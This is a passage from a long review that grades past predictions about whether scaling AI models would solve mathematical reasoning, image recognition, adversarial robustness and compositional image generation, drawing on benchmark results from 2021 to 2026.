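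(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(1.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.28 points per tenfold increase

(40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26 tenfold increases

1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

The arithmetic is correct, but it extrapolates a 1.5-point difference over 26 orders of magnitude. The same paper reports scores for two GPT-3 models that were given only a few examples, 3.0 percent at 13 billion parameters and 5.2 percent at 175 billion. Those scores imply a gain of 1.95 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which lowers the required size to about 10²⁹ parameters, a million times fewer. Neither model is close to feasible. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the one with 10³⁵ parameters would take about 10⁷² FLOP.

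Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models and budgets would be an impractical way to solve the MATH benchmark, and that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements". One of their results suggested that the kind of training data might matter more than model size. After extra training on millions of mathematics exercises, the smallest GPT-2 scored about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 130 times larger.

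DeepMind reached a similar view from a broader comparison. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models on the same 300 billion tokens and tested them on 152 tasks. The largest model, Gopher, beat the best smaller model by more than 25 percent on about half of the tasks. It gained less in mathematics, logic and common sense, and it did worse than a smaller model on some tests, including one of high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. But these tests were multiple choice, and the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability, so the models had no chance to work anything out in writing.

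### Writing out the steps

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation into that amount. A model that writes down intermediate results can read them back and use them for the next step. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that their 6-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when they trained it to give only the answer.

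Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the same effect without any training. They put eight solved problems, with the reasoning for each solution, in the model's input. The table shows how many GSM8K problems Google's PaLM models solved with and without this reasoning in the input.

| PaLM model | Answer only | With written reasoning |
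|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Between the two larger models, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 8.8 points without written reasoning and 28.7 points with it. Extending both lines to 80 percent, as Cobbe and colleagues did with theirs, gives an estimate of about 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters without written reasoning and about 3.4 × 10¹² with it. Changing the prompt for the same models thus lowered the estimate more than a millionfold.

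Prompting doesn't account for the whole error in the 2021 estimate, since the models it was based on also wrote out their steps. Their trend predicts about 39 percent for a model of PaLM's size, but PaLM got 57 percent. PaLM had more training text than GPT-3, which probably helped. The assumption of a straight-line trend was also doubtful. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time solves a five-step problem 8 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves it 59 percent of the time. As with GPT-3's sums, steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden jump in the share of problems solved.

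Size still mattered, because most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning. Their steps were fluent but illogical. This may explain why Hendrycks and colleagues, whose best models were small, had found that writing a solution first made the answers worse.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from extra computation alone. They had a 137-billion-parameter model write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then give its answer. It solved 6.4 percent of the problems this way, compared with 6.5 percent when it answered directly and 14.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. In this experiment, extra inference compute helped only when the model used it for useful intermediate steps.

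### What Minerva added besides size

On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent on MATH. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained the finished PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and from web pages cleaned in a way that kept their formulas intact. Their prompt contained four problems with written solutions. Minerva solved each problem many times (64 times for the largest model, 256 for the others), and they took the most common final answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong attempts seldom agree.

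| Parameters | PaLM, MATH score | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the PaLM column, only size changes. The score rises about 4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40 percent, which is far fewer than 10³⁵ but still far out of reach. The smallest Minerva, with a single attempt, beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Size still helped once the new methods were in place. In the last column, the largest model scored twice as high as the smallest, even though it had much less of the extra training.

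The 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40 percent with about a third of GPT-3's parameters. It used about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP over both stages of training, nearly the same as GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. More and better-chosen text, a smaller model and written reasoning raised the score from GPT-3's 5.2 percent to 27.6 percent, and voting raised it to 43.4 percent.

Models solved most of the school problems at about the same time. The largest Minerva scored 78.5 percent on GSM8K with voting, and later in 2022 another Google team passed 80 percent by training PaLM on its own step-by-step solutions. Both extrapolations of 2021 therefore get the grade *arrived by another method*. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger models of the same kind would not be a practical route, and Rae and colleagues' doubts have also held up. The word "algorithmic" perhaps suggested something harder than was needed,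 since a better prompt, cleaner data and voting were enough to pass 40 percent in 15 months.

Professional forecasters missed this as well. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to create MATH, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 percent by June 2022 and just over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt had thought the second figure surprisingly high, but Minerva reached it three years early, scoring 50.3 percent on the day the first forecasts closed. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made their forecasts look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded team, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

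The contest forecast for 2025 *held with added methods*, since the forecasters named an ability and a date but did not specify a method. The following year's forecasts were better. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, from a fine-tuned GPT-4, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast. He attributed about a third of that year's gain to a larger model.

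### Training models to reason

Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, models mostly learned to reason by imitating solutions that people had written. The new model also learned by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method a few months later. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known. A program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to correct ones more likely. Nobody has to supply the reasoning. The model can learn for itself that it helps to check a result or abandon a failing approach, much as a Go program learns good moves by winning.

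OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved fewer than two questions on average. With a single attempt, o1 solved 11.1, or 74 percent. A vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for GPT-4o. Barnett (2021) had asked forecasters to predict the best MATH result before 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the best result turned out to be o1's 94.8 percent.

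OpenAI reported that o1 improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute, as in pre-training. Narayanan and colleagues complained that the compute axis had no numbers, so readers couldn't tell how far the trend went. They also expected long reasoning to help mainly with problems that have a clear right answer. They argued that a model that doesn't know a language's idioms can't work them out by thinking longer.

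Once large models could reason, small ones could learn from them. In *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote a large set of school math problems with solutions written as short programs. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 81.5 percent on GSM8K, with a verifier choosing among its attempts. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach that score. On MATH, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9 percent in 2021. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 84.9 percent on 500 of the MATH problems for a model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

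These results show that a small model can solve such problems. But in both cases a much larger model had produced the training material, so scale may still have been necessary. The small models are also more limited than the scores suggest. The one that learned from R1 solved only 29 percent of the 2024 AIME, and that figure varied by about five points from run to run.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of pre-training

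Reasoning models changed the method and often the amount of compute as well. The nearest thing to a test of larger pre-training alone came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, which answered without first producing a long chain of reasoning. The table compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, using scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). The last column shows GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o as a share of o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o.

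| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 35% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 24% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | Already ahead |

The pattern resembles Gopher's. Relative to the reasoning model, the larger model gained most on tests that depend heavily on knowledge and least on tests that require many correct steps in a row. Still, its fourfold improvement on the AIME contradicts the stronger view that bigger pre-training runs do nothing for mathematics.

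The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI has published neither the size of GPT-4.5 nor its training compute, and says that the model's architecture and optimization also improved. The *GPT-4.5 system card* lists new supervision techniques, fine-tuning and learning from human ratings. All of these could have raised GPT-4.5's scores, so the scores more likely overstate than understate what pre-training alone achieved. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 answers at once and was compared with o3-mini, which can spend thousands of tokens on a problem. Reinforcement learning on top of GPT-4.5 might have produced a better reasoner than o3-mini, and OpenAI presented larger pre-training runs as a foundation for that kind of training.

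Six months later OpenAI released an open model that reasons before answering and has only 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI, it scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, within a fraction of a point of GPT-4.5. It scored 96.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, although it could run programs during the exam and GPT-4.5 could not.

The expectation that enough pre-training would bring expert reasoning therefore gets the grade *arrived by another method*, at least for competition mathematics. OpenAI's more general claim in the announcement, that every tenfold increase in compute brings "novel capabilities", *cannot be graded* because it does not specify which ones.

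### Does this vindicate scale?

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also improve with more compute, so supporters of scale can count them as a success. *o1 a technical primer* makes this case using Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson", which favors two general methods, learning and search. A decade of larger pre-training runs had used learning, and o1 added something like search. On this reading, o1 is what the essay would lead one to expect.

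Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further. In a 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast he described what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. It says that seven things matter and that clever techniques matter much less. The seven are

- raw compute,
- the quantity of data,
- the quality and breadth of the data,
- the length of training,
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning rewards for reaching a goal, and
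- two kinds of numerical housekeeping that keep a large training run stable.

Amodei said that his 2017 view of scaling was "a hypothesis I still hold" and that he had seen very little that didn't fit it. He cited reinforcement learning, where scores on contests such as the AIME rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, just as pre-training had improved along a regular curve. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* accepts that he describes his earlier view accurately and that it is basically unchanged.

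The hypothesis implies that a company should look for simple objectives and train on them with more data and compute, and that this approach would beat programs with hand-written mathematical rules, as it has. But the hypothesis is much broader than a claim about scale alone. It includes the quality of data, which covers Minerva's cleaned-up formulas, and a scalable objective, which covers the rewards that trained o1. When a larger model fails and a new kind of training succeeds, that result also fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis also does not specify in advance which objective will bring which ability, or when. It *cannot be graded* as a claim that quantity is enough.

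The first reasoning models used a new training method, but later giving that same training more problems and more compute counts as scale. Doing so continued to improve results, though developers rarely change only the amount of training. OpenAI claimed in its o1 announcement that more of this training and more thinking time improve results, and that claim has so far *held with added methods*.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years one of the best-known believers in scale, has drawn a different conclusion from the same events. At the end of 2024 he told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. Narayanan and colleagues quote him as adding, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." They point out that he had by then left to found Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its rivals, so he had a reason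 to say that money isn't decisive. Amodei runs one of those rivals and has the opposite incentive.

Sutskever was more specific in a November 2025 interview. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling between two ages of research, and predicted that models a hundred times larger would be better but not transformed (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). According to The Decoder, his reasons were that the text for pre-training is finite and that, although reinforcement learning is still growing, more resources no longer guarantee a leap in quality.

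Progress did not slow when models began to reason before answering. Epoch AI compares models by how long a human would need for the tasks they complete in half of attempts. By this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36, and GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25. Forecasters also got better at anticipating the pace. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score was 2 percent when the forecasting survey began and 24 percent once OpenAI's o3 appeared. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual best score was 40.7 percent.

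The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

Models have also progressed from exam questions to research problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate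 the best answers to hard optimization problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

None of this required anything like 10³⁵ parameters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is at most about 300 times the compute used to train the 62-billion-parameter Minerva. He also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which fits Sutskever's idea of a new age of research. But Sutskever's prediction *cannot be graded* yet, because it was about a hundredfold increase in scale, and no developer has reported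 one with the methods of 2025 held fixed.

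## Did more data and larger models solve image recognition?

Writing out the steps helps a model with a long calculation, but recognizing a fox in a photograph involves few steps to write out. One might therefore expect image recognition to depend more directly on data and model size. Researchers have also used the same image recognition test since 2012, which provides a long record of results.

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The usual test, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 more for testing. Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the label the classifier rates most probable matches the official one.

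### From 300 million images to 22 billion parameters

Networks grew much larger between 2012 and 2017, but most researchers still trained them on the same million or so photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a 101-layer convolutional network at Google on 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. After further training on ImageNet, the network scored 79.2 percent on that dataset, compared with 77.5 percent for one trained only on ImageNet.

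The study's best-known finding is that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. This finding comes from two other tasks, locating objects in a picture and outlining them. Sun and colleagues trained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, and each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Larger networks gained more from the data. On the location task, using all 300 million images raised the score of a 152-layer network by 3 points and that of a 50-layer network by 1.9.

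On ImageNet itself, using 250 times as much data lowered the error by only 1.7 points, from 22.5 percent to 20.8. If the error had followed the exponent of −0.31 that Baidu's researchers measured for images in the same year, it would have fallen to about 4 percent. However, Baidu measured the effect of adding more images of the same kind, while Google's extra images had different categories and noisier labels. Sun and colleagues also cut training short for lack of time, after two months on 50 chips.

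The next large increase came with a different design, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on about 4 billion images. Training with the usual method had broken down at around 8 billion parameters because some internal values grew too large, so the team had to add a step to limit them. The table compares the resulting model, ViT-22B, with two earlier ones. For each model, researchers left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a final layer to ImageNet.

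| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet with rechecked labels | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 89.0% | 90.6% | 69.6% |
| ViT-e | 3.9 billion | 89.3% | 90.7% | 71.5% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.5% | 90.9% | 74.3% |

Making the model more than five times larger added a quarter of a point on ImageNet. Retraining all of ViT-e on ImageNet at higher resolution helped more, bringing it to 90.9 percent. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the test itself, since many of the photographs show several things but have only one official label. The larger model gained almost 3 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, so scale was still helping more than the ImageNet result alone suggested.

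ViT-22B also fell short of Baidu's 2019 projection for images. It used about 30 times as many parameters and 40 times as many images as projected, but its error was 10.5 percent instead of 5 percent. The comparison is loose because the network and the data were of a different kind, but it shows how far off a projection can be when it assumes no minimum error.

Sun and colleagues expected modest gains from exponentially more data. That expectation *held with added methods*, namely much larger networks and changes in their design. Djolonga and colleagues claimed only that their model showed the potential for "LLM-like" scaling in vision. That claim *cannot be graded*, because they didn't name an ability.

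ViT-22B's mistakes were also more like people's than those of any earlier model. One test uses pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People identify the object by its outline 96 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent for most networks and 87 percent for a version of ViT-22B.

### Pictures that somebody has altered

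ImageNet accuracy is an average over ordinary photographs, so a network can score well on it and still fail when somebody changes the picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible changes that leave the object recognizable, such as colored patterns laid over the image, blur, or a drawing in place of a photograph. It measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly.

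This failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The two effects are hard to separate because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2, which was trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3 percent. Some of the models with the next-lowest rates were trained on about 155 times as many images. On a simpler version of the test with ten categories, six people stayed above 93 percent accuracy even with the heaviest patterns, while most of the models tested alongside them got much worse. So for visible changes, scale helps without any special training, but the choice of data also matters a lot.

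Adversarial images in the narrower sense are harder. An attacker alters them in a way that is too small for people to notice but is calculated to cause a mistake. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this several times. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of things, such as frogs and trucks. The standard attack may change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks.

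An ordinary network can have no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes one that gets 94.8 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and 0 percent under attack. The main defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network to label the altered versions correctly. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as normal.

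### Gwern's prediction and the theory behind it

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern predicted that the largest vision models would solve adversarial robustness, with "no further need for endless research publications" on new defenses. He based this on a theorem in Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

The theorem concerns how steeply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. If the output is nowhere steep, small changes to an image can't do much harm. Suppose there are *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers, and the network has *p* parameters. Under certain assumptions about the data, Bubeck and Sellke proved that any network that fits its examples more closely than the noise in them should allow has a maximum steepness of at least roughly

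√(*n* · *d* / *p*)

About *n* parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about *n* × *d*. A network with a hundredth of that many parameters must be at least ten times as steep somewhere.

Bubeck and Sellke then made what they called a highly speculative estimate for real images. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so they assumed that the effective value of *d* was about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, this gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Adversarially trained networks had between 100 million and 1 billion at the time, so perhaps there were no robust ones simply because nobody had built one large enough.

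ViT-22B has more than 10 billion parameters, but it also learned from far more images, and the required number of parameters grows with the number of training images. The estimate works out to 700 to 7,000 parameters per training image, and ViT-22B has about five. If the theorem applies to such a model at all, the largest vision models are further from meeting the requirement than their size suggests.

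More fundamentally, the theorem gives only a necessary condition. Bubeck and Sellke also show that a smooth fit exists at about *n* × *d* parameters, but not that training would find it or that it would classify new images correctly. They compare their estimate with experiments that used adversarial training, so those experiments don't support the idea that size makes special methods unnecessary.

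Results on CIFAR-10 show that meeting the theorem's necessary condition doesn't guarantee robustness. The training set has 50,000 images (*n*) of 3,072 numbers each (*d*), so *n* × *d* is about 150 million. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested networks with up to 266 million parameters. That should be enough to meet the condition when a network learns from those images alone, leaving aside constants that the theorem doesn't fix. None of the networks got above 60.14 percent robust accuracy, even with adversarial training.

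### How much compute would robustness take?

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks, varying their size, the strength of the training attacks, the length of training and whether they added a million artificial images. They took the best result at each level of compute and found that robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise it from 60 percent to about 61.4. Going from 60 to 90 percent would take more than 10¹⁷ times as much compute, though this figure is only illustrative because the exponent is rounded and a small change in it shifts the result by many orders of magnitude.

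The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They could not reproduce an earlier result, getting 59.9 percent with a recipe that was supposed to give 63.6, and other groups had already reached 71 percent. Their runs covered only a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy improved faster with the artificial images, so they recommended more work on extra data.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) followed up on this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitting curves that accounted for model size, the number of artificial images and how realistic those images were. The curves showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data, as Gopher had been. With a better balance of size and data, a network less than a third as large beat it by one percentage point using the same compute. Their largest network then set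 a new record of 73.7 percent.

The same curves predict that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, even with unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. It is also at least 10,000 times the compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, for a model that only classifies tiny pictures into ten groups.

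Human-level accuracy here is about 90 percent, which is also where the curves flatten out. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of them no longer matched their labels. In some, the attack had changed a recognizable horse so much that people also took it for another animal. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent.

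That makes the network look somewhat better, but the human figures are generous. They are based on the assumption that people would get right every image the network did, and the attacks were aimed at the network rather than at people. The sample was also small, with three researchers judging their own data.

Both studies used adversarial training, the kind of special method that Gwern expected to become unnecessary, so they tested an easier claim than his. But their networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the results don't rule out a change at tens of billions.

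Later work shows little sign of such a change. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90 percent confidence. They repeated this to map the region of images that the network classifies as cats. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of cats vary along roughly 10 to 20. Nearly every picture is therefore close to one that the network classifies as a cat. CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and captions, has the same problem, and a caption of random letters produced a region as large as a meaningful caption did. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but these were still far too large.

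Using more computation when running a model is not a general solution either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can raise accuracy on normal images without making the model more robust. The extra computation helped substantially when training had prepared the model to use it, though most of the models tested were small.

Gwern's prediction covered the two years after May 2022, and its grade is *not arrived*. In a 2025 note he called it "not yet proven" and said the line of research had been abandoned, partly because developers had turned to smaller models. Experiments with very large networks may have stopped, but mathematicians are still extending the theorem, for example in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026). Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that robust ImageNet models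 need 10 to 100 billion parameters *cannot be graded*, because nobody seems to have adversarially trained a network of that size on ImageNet.

### What current models fail to see

Adversarial images require an attacker, as the losing positions in Go did. But current multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, also make mistakes on simple, unaltered pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score counts a group only if the model answers every question correctly on all four attempts.

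The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86 percent on the strict score. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second model from another company put the share of perception errors at 72 percent.

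Extra reasoning did little for perception. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its average reasoning per answer rose from 29 tokens to 6,616. Its strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. A model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts, however long it continues.

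Larger models don't always perform better either. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored 77.3 percent on vision, ahead of the flagship Carbon. Still, models' perception is improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2 percent. One can't tell from the scores whether scale or better training made the difference.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel had got it wrong at least once, so an obvious objection is that the test was built to make models look bad. They reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. This is a good answer to the concern that the questions only capture quirks of the panel, but it doesn't make them typical of what people ask, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

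The choice of questions also affects the 73 percent figure. Pictures accompany 58 percent of the questions, so a question with a picture produced roughly twice as many wrong answers as one without, a smaller difference than the 73 percent suggests. The effort comparison is less open to this objection because the model answered the same questions both times.

Individual people correctly answered 90.8 percent of the questions they tried, which is below the top models' single-attempt scores, and nobody gave people the strict test with repeated attempts. The test therefore does not show that people see better than the best models overall. It is clearer that people and models have different weaknesses. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did worst on the visual ones.

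Other recent tests also point to perception as a source of failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments from pictures, attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong guesses about things the picture implies but does not show. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 16 percent of its questions in each of three runs, and the same 62 percent of its counting questions. Models with better overall scores were not better at every visual skill.

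*FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about distances in pictures of real scenes, such as whether one object is within a certain number of centimeters of another. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people still did better than all the standard models.

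## Did larger models learn to draw what they were asked and to model the physical world?

An image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. In 2022 the best generators could draw foxes, astronauts and lipstick, but when the prompt specified lipstick on the fox, they often put it on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description as described.

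DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, often gave colors to the wrong objects. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt guides these steps mostly through a single list of numbers from the network CLIP. This list captures that a scene contains something red and something blue better than it captures which object is which color.

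### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all of these problems.

Alexander's evidence came from language models. Gary Marcus had published nine prompts on which GPT-2 made elementary mistakes, and OpenAI's newest version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave the newest version 4.5 points. He called that version bigger, but OpenAI's newest models at the time differed from the original GPT-3 mainly in their training, so the comparison between the two GPT-3 versions is weak evidence about size.

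A reader called Vitor objected that following such prompts takes an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be as hard as building general AI. The two bet $100 on five pictures:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
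- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

On 1 June 2025, the best generator available would get ten attempts at each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes. Gwern would settle disputes. Ten attempts make passing easier than it sounds, because a generator that gets a scene right one time in five has an 89 percent chance of at least one correct picture in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

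| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The two verdicts on Imagen led to a dispute. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory. Google had blocked Imagen from drawing people, so he had used robots instead. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, then had ten of its workers judge the pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. Half of the workers accepted the llama, but some of the others doubted that the globe on its rump was a bell. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander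 withdrew his claim.

Forecasters were too optimistic as well. The community forecast for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90 percent, but DALL-E 3 still left the key out of the raven's mouth and the bell off the llama's tail. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o later drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

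### What closed the gap

Google published the best evidence for Alexander's title in the same month as the bet. Its model Parti turns a picture into about a thousand tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts text. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares four sizes of Parti, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. One prompt described a kangaroo in an orange hoodie in front of the Sydney Opera House, holding a sign that says "Welcome Friends!" Only the largest model wrote the sign legibly. When raters compared the two largest models, they thought the larger one matched the prompt better 76 percent of the time.

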